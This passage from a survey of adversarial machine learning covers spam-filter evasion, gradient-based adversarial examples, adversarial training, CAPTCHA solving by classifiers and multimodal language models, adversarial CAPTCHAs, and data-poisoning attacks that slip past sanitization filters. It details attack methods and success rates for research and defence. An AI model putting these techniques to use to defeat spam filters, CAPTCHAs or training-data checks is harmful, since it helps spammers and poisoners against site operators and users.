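
Here *x*ᵢ records whether word *i* appears. The filter blocks a message when the total exceeds a threshold, so it is a linear classifier with a weight for each word. Words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam have negative weights. A spammer can add these "good words", starting with those that have the most negative weights, until the total falls below the threshold.

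Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tested evasion of a naive Bayes spam filter on mail from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer knew the filter completely. Before the attack, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

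Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it identified the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, and counted their probability as evidence of spam. Under the added-word attack, it missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. However, the method needed the spammer's costs as input and relied on him assuming that he faced an ordinary filter. When the two sides took turns adapting, they alternated between two states instead of settling. Words that the spammer overused became evidence of spam, so he dropped them, and after a round without them they became evidence of legitimate mail again.

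In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how a spammer could find good words without knowing the filter's weights. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters are linear, but maximum entropy training sets the weights specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. With both thresholds set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

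A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words to add to a message to get it through. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used them. Words that are common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better.

A spammer who has an account behind the filter can send test messages. He starts with a legitimate message and changes it one word at a time into a spam message until the filter blocks it. The blocked version is then one word past the threshold. He adds each dictionary word in turn to this version, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. A longer procedure finds the best words by testing them against words with positive weights. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

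| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The more accurate filter was easier to evade once the spammer could send test messages, because it relied heavily on a few words. On a common scale, its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. Penalising large weights more strongly during training meant the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, though naive Bayes was still harder to evade. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek went beyond spam and gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers.

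Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. An attack using the first good words to be found reduced the spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters again blocked about as much spam as they had before it. Retraining works only if the filter's operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining on incoming mail also gives an attacker a chance to poison the filter.

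### Following the gradient

Against a linear classifier, the best direction of attack is the same everywhere. Against a curved boundary it changes from point to point, so the attacker has to recompute it as he goes. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, described a general method for doing this. Let *g*(**x**) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input **x**⁰, the attacker solves

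minimise *g*(**x**) subject to *d*(**x**, **x**⁰) ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ

where *d* measures the size of the change and *d*ₘₐₓ is the budget. He computes the gradient of *g* at the current point, moves a short distance against it, and returns to the edge of the permitted region if the step has taken him outside. He repeats this until the score stops falling. The method works on any classifier whose score has a computable gradient, including RBF SVMs and neural networks.

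Descent can fail if it leads into a region with hardly any training data. The score there may be flat, which leaves the attacker no direction to follow. If he is working with a substitute model, its score there also reveals little about the real classifier's. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective:

minimise *g*(**x**) − (*λ* / *n*) Σᵢ *k*((**x** − **x**ᵢ) / *h*)

The sum runs over *n* known legitimate examples **x**ᵢ. The function *k* measures similarity, which falls with distance at a rate set by *h*. The sum is large where legitimate examples are dense, so the new term draws the attack input towards them, with a strength set by *λ*. Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry term because it makes the attack input resemble genuine members of the class it imitates.

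The first example of the effect used a linear SVM trained on 100 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7. The attacker could change an image by 5,000 grey levels in total, about 2.5% of the largest possible change. Without the mimicry term, the attack produced an altered 3 that the SVM classified as a 7, although it looked little like one. With the term, the altered image visibly mixed the two digits.

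For the more practical test, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files and counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in them. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attacker only to increase the counts. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of legitimate files.

An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM almost always evaded it after adding 5 to 10 keywords. RBF SVMs withstood more changes. Neural networks at first seemed much more secure than either because the attack was weak. Their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps. The mimicry term gave the search a direction, and the attack then succeeded far more often. Against linear SVMs, the same term made the attack less efficient because it led the search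 away from the direct route.

Biggio and colleagues then repeated the test with a gray-box attacker. The attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as in the original training set, labelled them with the real classifier and trained a substitute on them. Without the mimicry term, these attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those with full knowledge.

As a countermeasure, Biggio and colleagues proposed classifiers that enclose the legitimate class tightly and treat regions with few training examples as suspicious. An attacker would then have to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible if the file must still carry working malicious code. Biggio and colleagues expected such classifiers to raise more false alarms. Later defences that reject unfamiliar inputs followed the same principle and had the same drawback.

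### Deep networks

Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples for deep image classifiers. For an image **x** and a chosen wrong class *l*, they looked for the smallest change **r** that made the network return *l*. This is hard to solve directly, so they minimised

*c*‖**r**‖ + loss(**x** + **r**, *l*)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first part keeps the change small and the second moves the image towards class *l*. They adjusted the constant *c* in search of a change just large enough to work.

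One of their targets was AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They made it classify various images as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise of a similar size had almost no effect on accuracy. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets that lie close to nearly every image but that random sampling almost never hits.

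They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of nearly 800,000 for the whole network. A sufficiently low limit would guarantee that small changes cannot alter the output, but a limit this high does not prove that they can.

### The linear argument

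Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a different explanation, in which the cause is that networks behave too much like linear models. Take a linear score **w** · **x** and add a change **η**:

**w** · (**x** + **η**) = **w** · **x** + **w** · **η**

If no feature may change by more than *ε*, the attacker raises the score most by adding *ε* wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. Every term in **w** · **η** is then positive, and the score rises by

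*ε* Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and *ε* is 0.1. If the attacker matches the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, each pixel contributes 0.001 and the score rises by 0.784. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √784 × 0.001 = 0.028. The matched change moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount. This explains how a classifier can tolerate heavy noise and still fail under a much smaller planned change.

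A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. They therefore treated the loss as linear near the image and applied the same rule to its gradient:

**x′** = **x** + *ε* sign(∇ₓ loss)

This fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the earlier attack on deep networks needed a full optimisation. For a two-class linear model, it gives the most damaging change possible within the budget. With *ε* = 0.25, it raised the error of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, a type of neural network built from piecewise linear units, reached 89.4% error when classifying all ten digits.

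A large number of pixels does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable. If a designer replaces each pixel in the example with four smaller ones of equal brightness, training can produce the same score with a quarter of the weight on each. The aligned change still moves the score by 0.784, and only the effect of random noise falls, from 0.028 to 0.014. The weights must also be large relative to the difference in score between the classes, and the argument does not explain why training would produce such weights.

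The argument's assumption that a network is linear around the image is also doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version through a network made of linear pieces. The line crossed many pieces, which contradicts the assumption, and directions chosen by the fast gradient sign method tended to cross more pieces than random directions did. A weaker version of the argument could still hold, since small aligned changes can add up if the slopes in successive pieces point in broadly similar directions.

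The main rival account, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that adversarial examples arise from features that are useful but fragile. Some faint patterns in images help to predict the correct class, even though people do not notice them. Training uses these patterns because they reduce the loss, but a small change to the image can reverse them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since one describes how small changes accumulate and the other suggests why the network responds to them at all. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still studied it for convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers.

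### RBF networks lose confidence

If linear behaviour makes classifiers vulnerable, a model whose score for a class falls with distance from a learned centre should resist attacks better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple RBF network, which gives each class a high probability only near that class's centre. These probabilities need not sum to one, so the network can give all ten digits a low probability. The table shows the results on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method with *ε* = 0.25.

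| Classifier | Error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network still misclassified many altered images, but with very low confidence. Its average confidence on unaltered test images was 60.6%, so a rejection threshold between that average and the one for its errors could separate many altered images from clean ones. The number depends on the spread of the individual scores, which can't be determined from the averages.

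Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network did so for 98% of the images, the linear classifier for 60%, and the RBF network for none.

RBF networks classify images by closeness in pixel values, so they generalise poorly when, for example, a digit appears in a different position. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks with similar properties, but those that resisted the attacks had high error even on their training data. Later rejection methods, including deep neural rejection, avoid this difficulty by fitting RBF SVMs to the representations of an ordinary trained network.

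### Projected gradient descent and maximum-confidence attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step in a direction that is reliable only near the starting image. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues extended it to an iterative version in 2016. Researchers now commonly use a form called projected gradient descent (PGD), which has the same structure as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors. With an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

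1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the current image.
3. Move each pixel a small distance *a* in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than *ε* from its original value, set it back to the limit. Do the same if it is outside the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

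Step 4 is the projection. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, the budget is 8/255, each step is a tenth of that, and the attack runs for 20 or 100 steps. A pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after ten steps. The remaining steps let other pixels reverse direction as the gradient changes.

The same steps can serve a maximum-confidence attack. A defender can stop a barely successful attack by slightly moving the threshold, so Biggio and colleagues had the attacker use the whole budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. With several classes, one way to do this is to maximise

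*s*(wrong class) − *s*(true class)

where *s* is the classifier's score for a class. The attacker runs the steps above on this difference instead of the loss and continues after the classification has changed. He can repeat the search for each wrong class and keep the most confident result.

Suppose an image in the 784-pixel example has a score of 0.3, and the classifier decides by the sign. Changing each pixel by 0.039 lowers the score by 0.306, just enough to make it negative. A defender who rejects scores between −0.2 and 0.2 would catch this image. With the full budget of 0.1 per pixel, the attacker can lower the score to −0.484, which is outside the rejected range, so the defender accepts the wrong answer.

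The RBF result is limited because the fast gradient sign method took one step to increase the loss and did not search for an input that the model would misclassify with high confidence. To raise the confidence of an RBF model, an attacker has to bring the image, or its representation, close to examples of the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues did not measure how often an attacker could do this within the limit on changes to the image.

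### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training networks on each. They altered test images until a network trained on the first half misclassified all of them, then gave the same images to a network of the same design trained on the second half. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size.

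When they enlarged the same alterations by about 60%, to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. A network with a different design, trained on the same half of the data as the first, misclassified 98%. Changes that only just fool one model often fail against another, so an attacker who relies on transfer has good reason to make the largest changes allowed.

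Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because they lie in broad regions rather than tiny pockets. When they moved an image steadily in the gradient sign direction, it stayed misclassified over a wide range of *ε*. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact position, the same change can fool two models that have learned similar weights. To test this, they altered images to fool a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

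Combining models offered little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, misclassified 91.1% of images designed to fool the whole ensemble. When the attack targeted only one member, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9%.

### Simple models are not always the most vulnerable

Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST that simple models are not necessarily the weakest, although the linear argument might suggest they are. They measured the average distortion needed to make each model misclassify every training image. Three of the models were linear and differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights.

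| Model | Test error | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

Fooling the most constrained linear model took more than twice as much distortion as fooling either neural network, while the least constrained linear model was about as vulnerable as the networks. The size of the weights mattered more here than the number of layers. Lowd and Meek found the same effect in spam filters, where a stronger penalty on large weights made the maximum entropy filter harder to evade.

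The extra robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images, and the most robust model in the table misclassified a fifth of them. A strong penalty is also not always enough. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier halves the effect of an attack, but it also halves the score of every clean input, so the attacker needs the same change as before. A penalty helps when it spreads the weight over more features, so that the classifier does not depend on a few that are easy to change.

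### Adversarial training and current robust accuracy

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training process. For a linear classifier the effect can be written exactly. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the usual logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−*y* *f*(**x**))). The worst change within the budget lowers *y* *f*(**x**) by *ε* Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|, so training against it means minimising

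log(1 + exp(*ε* Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| − *y* *f*(**x**)))

In the 784-pixel example, a training image must be on the correct side of the boundary by more than 0.784 to remain correctly classified under attack. This penalty has little effect on examples that are far enough from the boundary, unlike an ordinary penalty on large weights.

No such formula is available for deep networks, so Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training and weighted them equally with clean images. The maxout network's error under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on clean digits.

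This result has limited value as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the same one-step method they had used in training, so a stronger attack might have done more damage. When the trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a rejection threshold would have missed many of these errors.

Developers now often train on examples produced by PGD, which takes longer than ordinary training because each step requires several gradient calculations. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows each colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps (an L∞ limit of 8/255). Evaluators use AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that includes two automated forms of PGD and one method that needs no gradients. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under this test.

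*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on that leaderboard. The benchmark tracker CodeSOTA, in *Adversarial Robustness*, omits this network but lists another by Peng and colleagues at 71.1%, so the best robust accuracy is at least that high. Smaller networks do much worse. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained on PGD examples reached 47.0% with a budget of 8/255 and 11.5% with 32/255.

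Robustness still reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models classified 82% to 94% of these images correctly, while the best conventional model reached 99.4%.

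## 2013 to 2026: CAPTCHAs, read by classifiers and defended with adversarial images

An automated CAPTCHA solver usually relies on a classifier to read the puzzle. Solving the puzzle defeats the test set by the website (the site), but it isn't an attack on the classifier. The site can attack the classifier by adding adversarial noise that makes it misread a puzzle people can still read. This is evasion with the usual roles reversed, since the site is the attacker and the classifier belongs to a spammer. Because "attack" can mean either activity, *A blessing in disguise* (2019) calls defeating the test a CAPTCHA crack and fooling the classifier an adversarial attack.

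### From distorted text to photographs

The search engine AltaVista used an early form of CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from adding spam links to its database. Later designs distorted and overlapped the characters, which defeated the character-recognition software of the time but not neural networks. In 2013 Google researchers described a network that read house numbers in Street View photographs, and they also tried it on the company's own CAPTCHAs. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) repeats Google's figures, which show that people read the most distorted texts correctly 33% of the time and the network 99.8%. More distortion would therefore have kept out people rather than programs.

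Many sites switched to CAPTCHAs that use photographs. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 first checks a visitor's cookies and search history. If these are inconclusive, it shows a grid of images, and the visitor must select the squares that contain a named object. In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported that their solver, built on object-detection networks, passed all of these challenges, compared with 68% to 71% for earlier solvers. They also found evidence that the service relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, so a solver's success does not depend only on reading the images.

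### Multimodal models

Earlier solvers had to be trained on the kind of puzzle they would solve. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can work directly from the picture and the site's instruction. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models solve CAPTCHAs without special training. They used 378 puzzles of 18 types from a collection that draws on both real services and synthetic sources. They count seven models, but two of these are GPT-5.1 with and without its reasoning mode. The tests ran offline against stored answers, so they measure how well the models read the puzzles but leave out any checks on the visitor's behaviour.

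Given only the site's instructions, the models solved an average of 42.3% of the puzzles on the first attempt. Prompts written for each type of puzzle raised this to 43.4%, and GPT-5, the best performer, reached 60.7%. On 11 of the 18 types, most of which ask the user to recognise or match objects, the models' average was above 40%, and GPT-5 often exceeded 80%. The average was below 20% on six types and around 30% on the remaining one, which involves clicking on geometric shapes.

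Sites usually allow a few attempts, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the chance of passing within *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With three attempts, a solver that is right 40% of the time passes 78% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time passes 94% of the time. The table gives GPT-5's results on the six hard CAPTCHA types. In the last column, the model had access to its earlier answers, including which ones had failed. Each figure in that column comes from only five runs, so 20% is a single success.

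| Task | One attempt | One attempt, after two worked examples | Three attempts, calculated | Three attempts, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click icons in a given order | 10% | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| Add up the dice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Select squares containing an object | 30% | 0% | 66% | 40% |
| Pick the largest area | 20% | 0% | 49% | 40% |
| Place a dot at the end of a path | 15% | 0% | 39% | 20% |
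| Match a rotation | 0% | 50% | 0% | 40% |

GPT-5 often described the right procedure and then gave the wrong answer. It explained how to trace a path, then clicked more than 700 pixels from the path's end. It correctly stated that only the top faces of the dice count, then gave a total of 92 instead of 69. Worked examples made it worse at selecting squares because it confused the example picture with the puzzle. When asked to find a bridge, for instance, it searched the example picture, which showed a night-time street festival.

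The seven configurations showed similar weaknesses on 80 puzzles from other sources. Together they succeeded in none of 140 attempts at counting holes, 6 of 210 at counting symbols and 17 of 210 at matching relations between objects.

For the easier types, GPT-5 took tens of seconds and cost less than 10 US cents per solved puzzle. The hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much per success. Services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs charge 0.5 to 2 cents and are right 80% to 90% of the time, so a spammer would do better to hire people than to pay anything near 10 cents for GPT-5. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the cost of the easier types as similar to that of human labour.

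The list of hard tasks may not last, since all the models date from 2025 and Wang and colleagues expect their results to shift as models improve. They also called each model directly and did not compare it with solvers such as Halligan and Oedipus, which add software around a model to plan actions or split a puzzle into steps.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues redesigned a puzzle that GPT-5 had solved more than 95% of the time. The original asked the user to select the squares showing a named animal, and the new version asks for a click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's success rate fell to zero, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 23.3% of the time and the open model Qwen3-VL 20%. By the formula above, a 23.3% success rate becomes 55% within three attempts, so the new puzzle is a weaker barrier than GPT-5's result suggests. Wang and colleagues argue that people will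 find it easy, but they give no human success rate alongside these figures.

### Noise that survives filtering

Adversarial noise changes a CAPTCHA's pixels but leaves the task the same. The solver can clean up the image before classifying it, a difficulty that most laboratory evasion attacks do not face. In *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017) found that ordinary adversarial noise was not enough for a secure CAPTCHA. Their photographic scheme, DeepCAPTCHA, uses what they call immutable adversarial noise, which is designed to keep causing misclassifications after attempts to remove it.

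Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, measured how easily standard adversarial noise can be removed from images of text. They made CAPTCHAs by joining four MNIST digits, and LeNet, a small digit-reading network, read 95.87% of them correctly. Adding noise from a standard attack limited by the L∞ norm reduced this to zero. Applying a smoothing filter raised accuracy to 28.24%, and smoothing the images and then turning every pixel black or white raised it to 94.15%.

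A site can try to account for the filter by treating it as an extra first layer of the solver's network when computing the gradient. Shi and colleagues found that this requires much more noise. If the site allows for both filtering and conversion to black and white, people can no longer read the characters either. Text is hard to protect because a solver needs only the shapes of the characters and can discard everything else. Discarding that much from a colour photograph would remove information the solver needs.

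For text CAPTCHAs, they instead alter the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry a character's general shape, and the high frequencies carry its edges and fine detail. The site changes only the high frequencies, in the directions that most reduce the classifier's score for the right answer, then converts the result back into an image. The changes spread over the whole image and alter the characters' edges, which a filter cannot easily restore.

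The table shows how often each solver read all four digits. The last column gives the solver's best result across nine filters, each followed by conversion to black and white.

| Solver | Ordinary CAPTCHA | With frequency noise | With noise, after the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet | 95.9% | 0.01% or less | 12% |
| Network in Network | 96.5% | 0% | 29% |
| Maxout network | 95.3% | 0% | 39% |

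The length of the puzzle makes the noise look more effective than it is, because a solver has to get every character right. If errors on different characters are independent, a solver that reads half the characters correctly solves only 6.25% of four-character puzzles, and the maxout network, which solved 39%, still read about 79% of the individual digits correctly.

Retraining helped the solver more. Shi and colleagues made noisy CAPTCHAs against a maxout network, then trained the solver, LeNet, on separate noisy examples. LeNet solved 21% to 28% of the site's CAPTCHAs when its training examples were made only against other networks, and 39% to 49% when they included some made against the maxout network. With two other defences from the research literature, the solver's success rate was 5% to 12%. Shi and colleagues conclude that their scheme is resilient because a spammer would not know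 which network and method the site had used. Yet a solver that is right 49% of the time would pass within three attempts 86% of the time.

### How people coped with the noise

Shi and colleagues asked 125 volunteers to solve both kinds of puzzle. The noise reduced their success rate from 92.8% to 88.0% on four-digit strings and from 87.2% to 82.2% on six-digit strings. In the image puzzle, volunteers had to pick the one candidate out of ten that belonged to the same category as a sample photograph. They chose correctly 80.0% of the time without noise and between 79.2% and 81.6% at five levels of noise.

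These results probably understate slightly how much the noise hinders people. Everyone solved the ordinary puzzles first, and the average time for an image puzzle fell from 19.7 seconds without noise to 11.5 seconds at the highest noise level. Shi and colleagues suggest that the volunteers became faster with practice. Practice could also have hidden some of the harm to their accuracy. In addition, most of the volunteers were between 16 and 30.

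The image noise worked well against classifiers when the site had designed it for the network the solver used. GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet-50, three standard image classifiers, each recognised between 52% and 64% of ordinary images but none of the images with noise designed against it. Noise designed for a different network was less reliable. ResNet-50 recognised 26% of one set made against GoogLeNet, and 33% after smoothing. A program could also pass by chance, since picking one of the ten candidates at random would be right 10% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not retrain any solver on the noisy photographs, because of the computing power required, so they tested the image scheme less severely than the text scheme.

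### Generating the picture from scratch

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, create each picture from a text prompt instead of a photograph. A language model expands a class name into a prompt such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl", and a diffusion model draws the scene by removing noise from a random starting point in many steps. At each step, the method uses gradients from three known classifiers to steer the picture towards a wrong class. It also uses CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, to keep the result close to the prompt.

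Du and colleagues report that their attack makes an unknown classifier give the wrong class nearly 99.4% of the time. The figure matches their result for attacking EfficientNet with gradients from three other networks, the highest of 20 such results. The other 19 range from 95.4% to 99.3%. Four methods for cleaning or randomising the images had little effect, and the attack still succeeded at least 95.7% of the time.

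The classifier was only partly unknown, because the published algorithm checks its answer at every step and stops as soon as that answer is wrong. The algorithm does not use the classifier's gradients, but it needs the classifier's decisions, which a site would not have for a spammer's private solver. The tests covered only conventional image networks, not multimodal models, and none of the networks were retrained on the generated pictures.

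There is also no human success rate to compare with the 99.4%. Du and colleagues judged the pictures by their CLIP scores. The original of an altered photograph shows the right answer, but a generated picture has only a prompt to check it against. If the prompt asks for a goldfish and the diffusion model draws something that does not look like one, a classifier that gives another answer counts as fooled, although a person might give that answer too.

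### Why the advantage passes to the solver

A site starts in a better position than most evasion attackers. Small changes to thousands of pixels add up and often transfer between networks, and the site can use visible noise as long as people can still solve the puzzle. Xu and colleagues point out that stronger noise is easier for the site to find and harder to remove.

The order of moves puts the site at a disadvantage. In ordinary evasion, the attacker studies a finished classifier and moves last. A site has to publish its puzzles, often without knowing which classifier will read them, and the solver's operator can then respond. Several of the researchers behind the 2019 experiments later reported on a large deployment of adversarial CAPTCHAs in *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2020). The paper criticised some earlier schemes for requiring advance knowledge of the solver's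 model.

The operator does not need to know how the site makes its noise, because every puzzle the site shows can serve as a training example. At 0.5 to 2 cents each, labels for 50,000 puzzles, the number the 2019 experiments used to train each text solver on ordinary CAPTCHAs, would cost $250 to $1,000. If the site changes its noise, the operator can retrain again, much as spammers and spam filters adapt to each other. Noise offers no protection if the operator pays people to solve the puzzles instead.

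### A solver that declines to answer

Most CAPTCHAs let users ask for another puzzle if they cannot read the first, which gives a solver a reject option. Wang and colleagues had their solver request a new puzzle only after a wrong answer, but it could also request one before answering, whenever its confidence is low.

Suppose a solver is confident about 30 puzzles in every 100 and right on 90% of them, but right on only 10% of the other 70. If it answers every puzzle, it is right 34% of the time and has a 71% chance of passing within three answers. If it answers only when confident, it looks at an average of 3.3 puzzles per answer, but it is right 90% of the time, about as often as a person, and has a 99.9% chance of passing within three answers. Under Chow's rule, a solver should reject more readily as the penalty for rejection falls, and requesting another puzzle may carry almost no penalty.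 Skipping puzzles helps only if the site limits wrong answers more strictly than requests for new puzzles. If wrong answers carry no penalty either, the solver may as well guess when it is unsure.

This gives the site a reason to aim for confident errors. The generation method of Du and colleagues does not aim for them, because it stops at the target classifier's first error, but the 2019 image scheme can keep adding noise after the classifier's answer has changed. Even without added noise, confidence is a poor guide to correctness on some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed. When it confused the example picture with the puzzle, it assigned high confidence to the answer that no square contained the object, so a confidence threshold would have let the wrong answer through. A site could also count requests for new puzzles towards its limit on attempts, but this would penalise people who cannot read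 a noisy puzzle and ask for another.

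## 2016 to 2026: filtering poisoned training data, and attacks that pass the filters

Reject On Negative Impact tested each training message by retraining the classifier with and without it, which takes too long on a large dataset. Most filters that researchers studied from 2016 onward use a faster rule. They score every training point by how unusual it looks, discard the highest-scoring points and train on the rest. The reasoning is that planted points can do little harm if they closely resemble clean data, so harmful ones should stand out. An attacker who knows the rule can look for the most harmful points that the filter accepts.

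### What a limit achieves

In the nearest-mean example, ten negative training points lay at −1 and ten positive ones at +1. A single point planted at +10 with a negative label moved the threshold from 0 to 0.5. If a filter discards any negative point above 2, the attacker's best choice is a point at exactly 2. The negative mean becomes (−10 + 2) / 11 = −0.73, and the threshold moves only to 0.14. To push the negative mean past the positive one, the attacker needs 21 planted points instead of three.

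The protection is weaker if the defender has to calculate the limit from poisoned data. Suppose the filter discards negative points that lie more than 3 from the negative mean, which puts the limit at 2 when the data is clean. Six points planted at 2 would move the threshold to 0.56. But planted points also pull the mean upwards, and the limit moves with it. If the attacker plants the six points at 3.8, the negative mean becomes 0.8. Each planted point then lies exactly 3 from the mean, so all six pass the filter and the threshold moves to 0.9.

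### Five rules for discarding a point

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that cover the common approaches.

| Filter | Score of a training point |
|---|---|
| Class mean | Distance from the mean of its class |
| Slab | Distance from the mean of its class, measured only along the line that joins the two class means |
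| Nearest neighbours | Distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour |
| Training loss | Loss under a classifier trained on all the data, including any poison |
| Singular values | Size of the part of the point that lies outside the main directions of the data |

The class-mean filter treats all features alike, whereas the slab filter ignores differences that do not help separate the classes. The training-loss filter relies on most of the data being clean, so that the trained classifier fits clean points better than planted ones. The last filter uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the data. For example, neighbouring pixels in images of digits tend to vary together, so clean images lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A planted image that departs from these patterns gets a high score.

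In the experiments, the defender fitted each filter to the whole training set, discarded the highest-scoring 5% of points in each class, and trained a linear SVM on the rest.

### Filters for reversed labels

Two other filters look for points whose labels disagree with those of similar points. Laishram and Phoha (2016) designed *Curie* to counter the 2012 SVM poisoning attack, which starts by copying a genuine point and giving the copy the wrong label. The features of such a point look ordinary, so a filter that checks only for unusual features would miss it.

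Curie first groups the training points into clusters by their features, ignoring the labels. It then treats the label as an extra feature, 0 for one class and *ω* for the other, and gives each point **x** the score

average over points **z** in the same cluster of ‖**x** − **z**‖² + *ω*² [labels differ]

The bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. A mislabelled point in a cluster of correctly labelled ones therefore gets a score about *ω*² higher than its neighbours. Curie discards points whose scores are more than a set number of standard deviations (1.645 in one experiment) above the average.

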